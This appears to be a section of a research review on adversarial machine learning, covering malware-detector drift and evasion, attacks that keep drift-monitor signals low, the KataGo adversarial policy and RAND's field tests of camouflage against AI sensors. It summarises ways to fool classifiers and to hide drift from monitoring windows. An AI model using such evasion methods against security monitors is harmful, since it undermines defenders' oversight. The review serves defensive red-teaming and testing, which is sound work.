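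Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, examined individual images. They assumed that natural images lie on a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. To know exactly where the manifold was, they made their own dataset, in which the manifold consisted of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, shifted, stretched and rotated.

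They then made small-perturbation examples and looked for the nearest point on the manifold to each one. The nearest point was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved almost straight off the manifold. *GeoDetect* (2026) provides similar, more recent evidence, reporting that small perturbations shift a vision-language model's internal features in directions that are rare for ordinary images.

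Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples on the manifold, but only by searching for them deliberately. These looked like meaningful edits, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. For real photographs and handwriting, they had to estimate the manifold with a generative model, so some of these examples may not have been exactly on it.

A small-perturbation attack can therefore be on or off the manifold. Many small-perturbation examples also fit the definition of an engineered near-OOD input, because they are unusual, resemble the training data and cause errors. The two classes overlap, but small-perturbation tests still leave a gap. They can find an off-manifold input only if it lies within ε of a known input, and a malicious program written from scratch probably doesn't.

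### Broader training data

Training on more varied data might shrink the uncovered region until it no longer matters, and there is some evidence for this. Sehwag and colleagues found that adversarial training with as little as 0.5% of the images in an out-of-distribution (OOD) dataset made a network much more robust to attacks that start from images in that dataset. They also report that robustness can extend to OOD datasets left out of training.

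In Stutz and colleagues' experiments, training on more examples from the same distribution reduced on-manifold errors, which they consider ordinary failures to generalise. It made little difference to robustness against ordinary small-perturbation attacks, which leave the manifold. Collecting more files of the same kind is therefore unlikely to protect a malware detector from files unlike those it was trained on.

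Training on very broad data does not seem to solve the problem either. Salvatore and colleagues repeated their measurement on CLIP, a model trained on a vast number of captioned images. The images that CLIP strongly matched to descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 directions, compared with about 20 for real photographs. The result was about the same for a string of nonsense letters.

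These samples started as noise and still looked like noise, so they are better evidence about far-OOD inputs than near-OOD ones. Broader data may well have helped more with near-OOD inputs. The strongest reply to the objection is that the boundary moves with the data. After a detector is retrained on last month's new malware, a different set of files is unfamiliar to it, and the attacker can search that set next. Each round of retraining may make the attacker's work harder, which is worthwhile, but testers still have to search the new set.

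### A difference in coverage

Standard classifications provide little support for treating these inputs as a new category. NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks on a trained classifier's inputs as evasion. Sehwag and colleagues describe the closest precedent, "open-world evasion attacks", and place them within an existing category of attacks that make a trained model give wrong answers. Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example as any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, and doubt that small perturbations are a different kind of security problem from other errors.

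Karunanayake and colleagues come closer to defining a separate category. Their diagram has one axis for changes in appearance and another for new categories of content, and it places "adversarial OOD" inputs where the two meet. But they define these as OOD inputs to which an attacker has added a perturbation, so a malicious file written from scratch would not qualify.

Theory also treats all these inputs together. Goldwasser and colleagues prove guarantees for a classifier that can abstain and can examine a whole batch of test inputs before answering, even if an attacker chose every input in the batch. No such guarantee is possible without abstention, because the training data may reveal nothing about the right answer for a distant input. In *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), a follow-up to that work, the main term in the bound on the classifier's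 loss is

α × (number of altered inputs) / n,

where n is the number of test inputs and α is the cost of abstaining on one. If the attacker alters 50 of 1,000 inputs and α is 0.1, the term is 0.005, whether the attacker changed one pixel in each image or replaced them all. These results assume that the right answers follow a fixed rule from a sufficiently simple family, so they don't directly protect a real malware detector. They do show that the size of a change has no special importance in principle.

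The difference is therefore in what the tests cover, not in the kind of attack. The target set A contains both small-perturbation examples and engineered near-OOD inputs, and the line between them depends on the tester's choice of ε. Raising the CIFAR-10 limit from 8 to 9 would reclassify some inputs without changing them. A separate heading in the scope is still useful, because without one a team can run both standard tests and reasonably believe it has finished.

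These inputs are harder to score automatically than small perturbations, which helps explain why testers so often omit them. A picture of a cat with a few slightly altered pixels is still a picture of a cat, so a program can reuse the original label and score thousands of attacks. An input that wasn't made by altering a labeled original has no label to reuse. Somebody has to look at the image, or run the file in a sealed environment to check that it still does damage, before the team can count it as a successful attack.

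## How do malware and intrusion detectors fare against such inputs?

Malware researchers ran into unfamiliar inputs early because malware authors constantly change their programs. An author might rewrite a program to steal something new, to run on the latest version of Windows, or to get past a particular detector. These changes all produce files that differ from the training data, so the unfamiliar files a detector receives are a mix of natural drift and deliberate evasion.

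Malware families turn over quickly. In a collection of Windows malware from 2024 used in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026), 27% to 50% of each month's families had not appeared the month before. Analysts can't label files at that pace. *Learn to Adapt* (Kuppa and Le-Khac, 2022) estimates that labelling just 0.01% of web data, which arrives at more than a million samples a day, would take eight hours of continuous work.

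Concept drift is a change over time in the joint distribution of inputs x and right answers y, which has two factors:

P_t(x, y) = P_t(x) · P_t(y | x).

The first factor describes which files turn up at time t, and the second describes the correct label for a given file. A new malware family mainly changes the first. The second changes if, for example, a company bans a remote-access tool it used to allow.

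An attacker can cause drift on purpose. Kuppa and Le-Khac describe an intrusion detector that protects an industrial plant and regularly retrains on recent data. An attacker who controls some of the plant's sensors changes their readings so slowly that neither the intrusion detector nor the drift detector raises an alarm. The system records the false readings as normal and later retrains on them, so the evasion also poisons the training data.

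### How quickly detectors go out of date

Researchers measure ageing by training a detector on old files and testing it on newer ones, but for years many studies of malware did not do this. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, noted that published F1 scores for Android malware detectors reached 0.99, and argued that two flaws in the tests commonly inflated such results. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged apps that are malicious, with recall R, the share of malicious apps that the detector flags:

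F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

One flaw in ten-fold cross-validation is that it ignores when apps appeared. Researchers divide their data at random into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth and repeat until they have tested on every part. The training data then usually include at least one member of every malware family, and they include apps newer than some of the test apps, whereas a detector in real use can't train on future malware.

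The other flaw is an unrealistic share of malware. Suppose a detector flags 80% of malicious apps and 5% of harmless ones. If 10% of the test apps are malicious, its precision is 0.64 and its F1 is 0.71. If 90% are malicious, the same detector's precision rises to 0.99 and its F1 to 0.89, because there are few harmless apps to flag by mistake.

*TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the same work, corrected both flaws using 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. It evaluated Drebin, which adds up weights for features such as the permissions an app requests, and DeepDrebin, which feeds the same features to a neural network. It trained both on apps from 2014 and then tested them on four years of newer apps without retraining.

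| F1 score | Cross-validation | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The yearly figures come from a measure called area under time (AUT), which for N monthly scores is

AUT = [1/(N − 1)] × Σ [F1(k) + F1(k + 1)]/2, with k running from 1 to N − 1.

This is close to a plain average. Over all 48 months it was 0.50 for Drebin and 0.49 for DeepDrebin. The neural network, DeepDrebin, did better than Drebin only in the second year.

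Most of the decline came from missed malware, the error malware authors want. Drebin's precision averaged 0.75 over the four years, but its recall only 0.39. Kan and colleagues raised recall to 0.75 by making malware 95% of the training data, but precision fell to 0.25 and false alarms rose from 3,201 to 48,891.

Nobody mounted a targeted attack on the detectors in this experiment, so the decline is a baseline, although some malware writers may have tried to evade detection. The test may also have been slightly easy because Kan and colleagues left out apps that one to three antivirus engines flagged, which were probably among the hardest to classify. They labeled an app malicious if at least four engines flagged it and harmless if none did.

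In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) found distribution shift in standard datasets for both network intrusion and malware. They recommend dividing a dataset into segments and using the differences in performance between them to estimate a "data decay rate", which indicates how long a system is likely to last before it needs complete retraining. The same approach can be applied to Drebin, whose F1 score averaged 0.74 in months seven to nine, 0.62 in months ten to twelve and 0.50 in months thirteen to fifteen. An owner who needed a score of at least 0.6 would have had to retrain it after about a year.

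Steier and colleagues point out that if only recent data are useful for retraining, there are fewer data to train on, which limits how good the detector can be.

Drift can also come from a change of environment. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) examines three detectors that judge programs by how they behave when run. The detectors caught 95% of malware at a 1% false-positive rate on recordings from sandboxes, which are sealed test environments, but they did worse on about a million recordings from real computers.

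The remedy for drift depends on its cause. In *Is It Overkill?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues distinguish new features, such as a call to a function that didn't exist when the detector was trained, from changes in how often the old features occur. A detector with a fixed list of features can't use new ones until its developers add them.

### Changing a feature vector and changing a program

A malware detector first turns a program z into a list of numbers, x = φ(z), and then classifies the list. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes attacks on the list from attacks on the program. In a feature-space attack, the attacker looks for a change δ such that the classifier labels x + δ benign. In a problem-space attack, the attacker must change the program itself and keep it working.

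For images the difference is small, because an attacker can set any pixel to any value. For software it is large. There is usually no formula that turns a list of features back into a program, and some lists match no working program at all. Pierazzi and colleagues identify four constraints on a real attack:

- the changes the attacker is able to make, such as adding code but not removing it;
- the behaviour the program must keep;
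- how genuine the result must look to an analyst;
- the clean-up it must survive, such as a tool that strips out unused code.

Network traffic has similar constraints, because altered packets still have to follow the protocol or the connection will fail.

Changing a real app also has side effects. Suppose a detector flags any app with a score above 0, and a malicious app scores 0.5. Adding a feature that is common in harmless apps would lower the score by 0.7, to −0.2. But if the code for that feature also needs a permission that raises the score by 0.3, the app ends up at 0.1 and the detector still flags it. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unintended changes side-effect features, η, so the classifier receives x + δ + η, where x is the app's original features and δ is the intended change.

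A problem-space attack on a program can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the corresponding constraints. The converse holds if the attacker can produce every permitted feature change in a real program, which is rarely possible for software. A successful feature-space attack is therefore a warning that a real attack might exist.

These constraints rule out many tiny changes, since a program can't contain half a function call, but allow some very large ones, since an attacker can add a great deal of code without affecting what the rest does. A small-perturbation test can therefore include files that nobody could build and miss files that an attacker could build easily.

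Pierazzi and colleagues tested their attack against two Android malware detectors, Drebin and Sec-SVM, using about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. Sec-SVM is a hardened version of Drebin that spreads its weights over more features, so an attacker has to change more of them. The attacker knew everything about the detector and added parts of harmless apps to malicious ones without changing the malicious code.

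Before the attack, Drebin detected 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, and Sec-SVM detected 4,108. The attack then got past both detectors with every app that the researchers' tools could modify without crashing, typically within minutes. The researchers checked that the modified apps installed and started, but could not test everything the apps might do.

The hardened detector was worse at catching unmodified malware, missing 31% of it compared with 10% for Drebin. An attacker with many different malicious apps could have benefited from the hardening without changing any of them.

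This attack comes close to producing inputs engineered to lie just outside the training distribution. The researchers limited the permissions they added, and the modified apps' other statistics stayed reasonably close to those of harmless apps. Each app still combined malicious code with pieces of unrelated programs, a mix that ordinary training data would seldom contain. But nobody measured how unfamiliar the apps were, and the researchers split their data at random to remove the effect of drift. They described the relationship between drift and deliberate evasion as unknown.

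### Evasion that keeps drift signals low

In *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, Acharya and Zhang (2026) asked whether an attacker can fool a malware classifier without alerting a drift monitor. They used 57,293 malicious and 77,142 harmless Windows files, each described by 2,381 features. The classifier was a small neural network that was more than 95% accurate on unaltered files.

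The attacker had white-box access and worked only in feature space. For each malicious file, the attack searched for a new feature list x′ that made the loss

L = L_evade(x′) + α·R(x′, x)

as small as possible. The first term is low when the classifier calls the file harmless. The second is a penalty for looking different from the original malware, and α sets its weight. A fixed budget also limited how far each feature could move, measured in standard deviations.

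The researchers then compared the classifier's outputs for altered and unaltered malware, using several measures of drift. One was the population stability index (PSI). It sorts the outputs into bins and adds up

PSI = Σ (c − r) · ln(c/r),

where r is the share of unaltered files in a bin and c is the share of altered ones. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 is negligible and one above 0.25 is serious.

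| Penalty | Budget per feature | Malware classified as harmless | Average PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 3.1% | 0.10 |
| None | 0.05 | 22.4% | 0.33 |
| None | 0.1 | 72.0% | 0.51 |
| Distance from the original | 0.1 | 3.1% | 0.08 |
| Distance from the original | 0.2 | 3.5% | 0.09 |
| Change in feature proportions | 0.1 | 52.7% | 0.38 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.1 | 58.5% | 0.30 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.2 | 94.9% | 0.33 |

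The least detectable attacks, which penalised distance, kept PSI below 0.1, but only about 3% of the malware evaded the classifier. That figure may overstate the attacks' effect, because Acharya and Zhang included any malware that the classifier already missed and did not report how much there was. A 3% miss rate before any attack would be unsurprising for a classifier with about 95% accuracy.

They conclude that penalising maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the difference between two batches, makes an attack easier to detect. That was true at their smallest budget, where hardly any attack succeeded, but at larger budgets this penalty gave the attacker more evasion for less drift than penalising changes in feature proportions. In one run with few search steps, 19.9% of the malware got through with a PSI of 0.20, below the usual level for a serious alarm. That could be enough for an attacker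 who needs only one working file.

The PSI figures are hard to interpret exactly. If the classifier labelled 3% of malware harmless before an attack and 72% afterwards, the PSI calculated from just the harmless and malicious labels would be about 3, much higher than the reported 0.51. The reported averages may measure something other than the classifier's outputs. They are probably still useful for comparing attacks with one another, but not for predicting at what point a real monitor would raise an alarm.

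The comparison also favours the defender, because it sets a batch made up entirely of attacked malware against a batch of unaltered malware. A monitor in use sees all incoming files, most of them harmless. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Steier and colleagues recommend and Acharya and Zhang also used, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If a share w of the traffic comes from the attacker and the rest has not changed, the gap is

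w · max |G − F| ≤ w,

where F is the cumulative distribution for ordinary traffic and G is the one for the attacker's files. If 1% of files are hostile, the gap can't exceed 0.01, however strange they are. With 10,000 files in each batch, chance alone produces a gap above 0.019 in about 5% of comparisons. A monitor of this kind can notice a flood of new malware, but it will probably miss a few files aimed at one company.

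Nobody has shown that these attacks would work with real programs. Acharya and Zhang changed feature values by fractions of a standard deviation but did not build any files. Many of the altered feature lists may therefore not match any working program. They also did not test any defences, such as adversarial training.

### Hiding drift in a data stream

An attacker might also exploit the way a monitor chooses which data to compare. Most drift detectors compare a window of recent data with a reference window. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, work out exactly which changes such a detector can't see. Suppose the data at time t are a mixture of two distributions,

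D_t = f(t)·P + (1 − f(t))·Q,

where f(t) is the share that comes from P. A detector that compares two neighbouring windows of length l misses the drift if f(t) = f(t + l) at all times, so that the pattern repeats once per window.

For example, suppose a detector compares the latest 100 files with the 100 before them. If 20 hostile files arrive at the same positions in every 100, any 100 consecutive files contain exactly 20 hostile ones, so the two windows always have the same mixture even though the traffic keeps changing.

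Hinder and colleagues tested this with artificial streams of 1,000 data points and ran each setup 500 times. They recorded the smallest p-value in each stream, where a value near 0 is clear evidence of change. When the pattern repeated every 100 points, a detector with two sliding windows of 100 points usually gave p-values between 0.27 and 0.39, so it did not detect the change. A detector with a growing reference window gave p-values of about 0, as did one with a fixed reference window of 150 points, but a fixed window of 100 points failed.

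The remedy is to run detectors with different windows, because an attacker then has to find a pattern that none of them detects. Hinder and colleagues also report that detectors that look for any change within a single window are not vulnerable to this kind of attack.

When a monitor applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to one feature at a time, the test also misses changes in how features occur together. Suppose half of all files have feature A and half have feature B. If the two always occurred together last month and never do this month, each feature is still present in half the files and the test finds no drift. A malware author could exploit this by combining familiar features in an unfamiliar way.

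The repeating pattern would be difficult to use against a busy malware detector. The attacker would need to know the window length and control when their files arrive, even as other people's files arrive in between. The start of a campaign would also change the mixture, so the pattern hides later activity better than the first wave. Hinder and colleagues themselves say that such attacks may be numerically unstable. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested attacks on malware drift detectors more directly in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*.

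### Can detectors that adapt to drift be made robust?

Regular updates are the obvious answer to drift, but an updated detector can still be easy to fool. Li and colleagues tested this on AdvDA, a detector that learns from many older files with labels and a few newer ones. Its training minimises

loss on old files + λ₁ × loss on new files + λ₂ × difference between old and new.

One part of the network measures the difference between old and new files by trying to tell them apart by their features, while another part adjusts the features to make that impossible. The classifier can then apply what it learned from old malware to new malware.

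The researchers first trained the detector on files from March to May 2024. Each month from July to November, they updated it with 500 labelled files from that month and tested it on the next month's malware. They set its threshold to give false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, and averaged the results.

A white-box attacker knew the whole model and changed the image that AdvDA makes from each file, shifting each value by at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 255 in a weaker attack and 8 in a stronger one. A black-box attacker saw only the detector's scores and used MalGuise, a published method that rearranges parts of a program's control flow without changing what the program does. Files could grow by no more than 5%.

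Without a defence, both white-box attacks succeeded every time, while the black-box attack succeeded 12.9% of the time. Retraining AdvDA on old and new files altered by the weaker white-box attack cut that attack's success rate from 100% to 3.2%. Retraining with only the new files altered cut it to 28.6%. The table shows how the main defences performed against the other two attacks.

| Training on attacked examples | Stronger white-box attack succeeds | Black-box attack succeeds | Unaltered malware detected | Training time per update |
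|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.2 hours |
| Weaker white-box, old and new files | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.9 hours |
| Stronger white-box, old and new files | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.9 hours |
| Black-box, new files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.8 hours |
| Black-box, old and new files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.4 hours |

Each defence worked mainly against the attack used to train it. Training on black-box attacks gave no protection against the white-box ones, and training on white-box attacks made little consistent difference against the black-box one. Training on a weak attack also gave poor protection against a stronger attack of the same kind. A red team that tested only one of these attacks could easily conclude that a detector was robust when another attack would defeat it.

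The lowest attack success rate in the black-box column is misleading. That detector, in the last row, catches about 31 of 100 malicious files before an attack and about 30 afterwards. The detector in the row above catches 70 before an attack and about 66 afterwards, if the measured success rate applies to all the malware it detects. Training on old files as well as new ones therefore helps the attacker overall, and it requires far more resources. Li and colleagues sensibly recommend using only the new files.

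The white-box and black-box results also differ in how realistic the attacks are. If the values in the image stand for bytes of the program, as is usual in such detectors, changing nearly all of them would break almost any program. The 100% success rate shows that the classifier is fragile, but not that an attacker could build working files that match the altered images. MalGuise produces working programs, so its 12.9% is better evidence about real attacks, at least for an attacker with the same limits on search time and file size.

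That fairly low figure is probably due more to the network's design than to its monthly updates. The same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against MalConv, a detector that reads raw bytes and doesn't adapt to drift. Li and colleagues suggest that AdvDA's image network responds mostly to a file's overall structure and so ignores small local changes. This is plausible, but they did not test the same network without adaptation. The success rate also varied a lot from month to month (standard deviation 8.8 percentage points).

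To compare the defences fairly, Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine versions of the detector had already caught, between 54 and 541 files depending on the month and threshold. Some versions caught little, so this selection favoured the most obvious malware and probably left out many files from new families. Both attacks also began with existing malware. The results are therefore little evidence of how the detector would handle a program written from scratch to look slightly unfamiliar, which might get through without any further change.

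As a next step, Li and colleagues propose running a detector trained on white-box attacks alongside one trained on black-box attacks, and flagging any file that either detects as malware. An attacker would have to evade both at once, but two detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless files could together wrongly flag up to 2%. Some malware detectors can instead abstain on unfamiliar files and leave the decision to an analyst.

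## How do cameras, autonomous vehicles and game-playing programs fare?

Malware authors have to keep their programs working, which limits the unfamiliar files they can send. People trying to get past a camera have more freedom, because they can wear, carry or do almost anything. A player facing a Go program has much less freedom, because the rules allow only certain moves. Unfamiliar inputs have defeated both camera systems and Go programs.

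### Eight Marines and a person detector

The best-known case comes from Squad X, a DARPA programme to give infantry squads better sensors and autonomous systems. The defence analyst Paul Scharre describes it in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* adds comments from him. A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of a sensor so that its software could learn to recognise people. On the seventh day, they tried to reach the robot carrying the sensor and touch it without being detected.

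All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, and two hid under a cardboard box, giggling loudly enough for the observers to hear. Another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he walked.

Scharre attributes the failure to distributional shift, because the Marines no longer looked or moved like the people in the training data. Testing on held-out footage of walking Marines would not have revealed the problem. The Marines didn't need access to the model's internals. They apparently knew what its training had covered because they had supplied the data, an advantage most intruders wouldn't have.

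The story illustrates well how people improvise, but it is weak evidence of how often improvisation works. It rests on one named witness, Phil Root of DARPA, who told it to Scharre. Press accounts give no date for the test and no error rates, and they differ slightly on details. WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023), for example, reports a week of training and 300 yards of somersaults. The most serious omission is how often the software detected Marines who simply walked up to it that day. If it missed many of them too, the disguises may not have mattered much. Scharre says the test doesn't show what AI could do in 2023, let alone now.

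### Training a program to beat KataGo

The evidence from Go is much better, because researchers played thousands of games and published many of them. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search explores how the game might continue. Search is measured in visits, each of which is roughly one position examined.

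In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat KataGo. The adversary's network started with random values and played against fixed copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions and moving to stronger versions with more search as it began to win. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This grey-box attack ran the network on chosen positions but did not use its weights directly. The adversary trained only on its own moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

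The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Repeating the attack on the patched version of KataGo produced a different adversary, which led the program to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

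| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search (patched) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 (patched) | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million (unpatched) | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million (unpatched) | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary's 72% win rate comes from only 50 games, so it could be off by about 12 percentage points either way, but the adversary was clearly still winning most games.

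The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but even amateurs beat the adversary. This is good evidence that the adversary exploits a specific weakness in KataGo and isn't simply stronger.

People can exploit the same weakness. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would normally make a professional almost certain to win. By comparison, PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo in a series in July 2026. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reports that Shin himself received a two-stone head start. The KataGo versions and playing conditions differed,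 but ordinary skill can't explain such a large contrast.

### Attempts to defend Go programs

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring was forming. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the newer networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

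*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others against new adversaries trained to beat each one. The second defence alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third was a Go program built around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. The 27% figure in the table comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind the study.

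| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attack wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
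| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by the same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly let the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from capturing one in return. Training this adversary took 6% as much computing power as training KataGo.

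The 4% result is evidence that the defences helped, and attackers needed more computing power to beat a program that searched deeply. Each defence worked well against the attacks it had been trained on. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the earlier adversaries. But its defence did not carry over reliably to rings of a different shape, whereas a person who can defend against one ring can defend against the others with little extra difficulty. Training on every variation is also hard, because finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

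Tseng and colleagues used the vision transformer to test a theory from KataGo's developer. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, so it might have learned a local rule for judging whether a group was safe, and that rule might fail on large rings. A transformer can compare distant points directly, but it lost too, including 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. The researchers concluded that self-play was a likely cause, since a program that only plays itself may never explore such positions.

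*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) complicates that explanation. They trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, without self-play. The original adversary then played each network 720 times from positions that already contained a ring. It succeeded in 70.4% of games against a purely convolutional network and 23.9% against one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. Both the type of network and its training data therefore seem to matter. A shortage of examples would help explain both sets of failures, since rings are presumably rare in human games as well as in self-play. It can't be the whole explanation, because KataGo still lost to new variations after training on many rings.

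The improvement to 23.9% may also not hold against a newly trained adversary. Ju and colleagues did not train one against their mixed network, and new adversaries defeated each defence in Tseng and colleagues' experiments. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that the KataGo project has since released its own transformer network, which plays better than its predecessors. Nobody appeared to have published a test of the ring attack on that network by early December 2026.

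### Why a board game matters for security

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because building a robust program should be easy there. The best programs are far better than any human, an attacker can choose only from the legal moves, and playing well on average doesn't inherently conflict with resisting attacks. Even under these favorable conditions, very high average skill did not make the programs robust.

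Public use didn't reveal the weakness either. Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness. Most of them were trying to play good Go, so they had little reason to try bad moves that happened to work. Similarly, a security camera that has run for years without a known failure may have filmed only ordinary visitors.

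Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. A long game gives the attacker many turns to steer towards a strange position, whereas a baggage scanner may scan a bag only once. Discovering the ring attack also took the equivalent of about 2,223 days, or roughly six years, of computing on one V100, a kind of graphics chip. Most burglars could not manage that much computing, but a government could, and once the method was published, a strong player could copy it for free.

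### RAND's case against elaborate attacks

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) argue in the RAND report *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* that attacks designed to hide objects are less of a threat to the US military than academic research implies. They imagined an enemy trying to hide a valuable object from cameras, radar and software that analyses intercepted speech. They assumed the enemy would have to change something physical or alter its own transmissions, since an enemy who had already broken into the computers could do worse things than alter a few pixels.

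The attacks worked well on a computer. A simple image classifier was right on 73% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. Under attack, its accuracy fell to 8% when the attacker knew everything about it and 18% when the attacker knew neither its design nor its training data, so secrecy gave only modest protection in that test.

The attacks were much less effective in the desert than in digital tests, where patterned patches had cut detection to nearly zero. The researchers attached similar printed patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone, but the patches worked only at some heights. At 100 feet, the software mistook the Jeep for two separate objects. Much above that, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the effect disappeared. Military aircraft watch from much further away, so a patch might have to be as big as a football field, which is too large for a moving vehicle.

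RAND's team also calculated that even a patch that worked on 99% of video frames would not hide a vehicle for long. At 30 frames a second, the software would detect it about once every

1/(30 × 0.01) ≈ 3.3 seconds.

This assumes that errors in different frames are independent, as the report says in a note. They probably aren't, because two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are almost identical. A patch that works in one frame is likely to work in the next hundred, so the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer. The argument about distance doesn't depend on this assumption and is more convincing.

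Simple tricks sometimes worked better. The researchers simulated a foot-wide metal reflector at the centre of each vehicle in a set of radar images. The software's score for finding and naming vehicles fell from 57 to 32 out of 100, and retraining on images with reflectors brought it back to 56. The researchers consider reflectors a poor way to hide vehicles, partly because the bright spots might attract attention.

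The audio experiment makes RAND's case most clearly. It measured how often software could identify 100 Mandarin speakers from recordings.

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed, almost inaudible noise | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Cutting the sampling rate by just 10% did substantial damage, although listeners could not hear the difference. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the computed attack, because its designers built it to fool transcription software, not software that identifies speakers. It also had advantages that an attacker would seldom have, including full knowledge of the transcription model and no radio interference. The cruder changes were easier to detect afterwards, which would matter if the defender was checking for tampering.

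These were small trials of particular models, and they excluded decoys. DARPA's SABER exercises may provide newer field evidence on vehicles and drones. RAND's main conclusion is still reasonable for aerial surveillance in 2022, but a camera ten metres from a door could capture a printed pattern much more clearly than an aerial camera could.

### Combining sensors

RAND's team recommends sensor fusion, which combines results from several kinds of sensor. A printed patch that confuses a camera does nothing to radar, so an attacker has to fool both. Suppose three sensors each miss 10% of intruders and wrongly react to 5% of harmless objects, with independent errors.

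| Rule for raising an alarm | Intruders missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 10% | 5% |
| At least two of three agree | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Any one of three reacts | 0.1% | 14.3% |

The majority rule improves both figures, but only because the errors are independent. If a disguise defeats two of the sensors at once, the majority rule misses every intruder who uses it. The "any one" rule would still catch 90% of them, but it would also produce many false alarms.

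Sensors can fail together even without an attacker. In March 2018, an experimental Uber car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from a crossing. The car had cameras, radar and lidar. According to Zhang and colleagues, who draw on the official investigation, two of the three failed to identify her correctly. The software changed its classification of her at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before impact. Each time, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path.

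RAND's team recommends that a system keep tracking an object even when it can't confidently classify it, instead of relying on a majority vote, which would not have helped. Uber later changed its software to retain earlier positions, and investigators reported that the new version would have avoided the collision. The same approach could help against disguise, because a system that can't identify a cardboard box can still detect that the box has moved 300 metres towards it.

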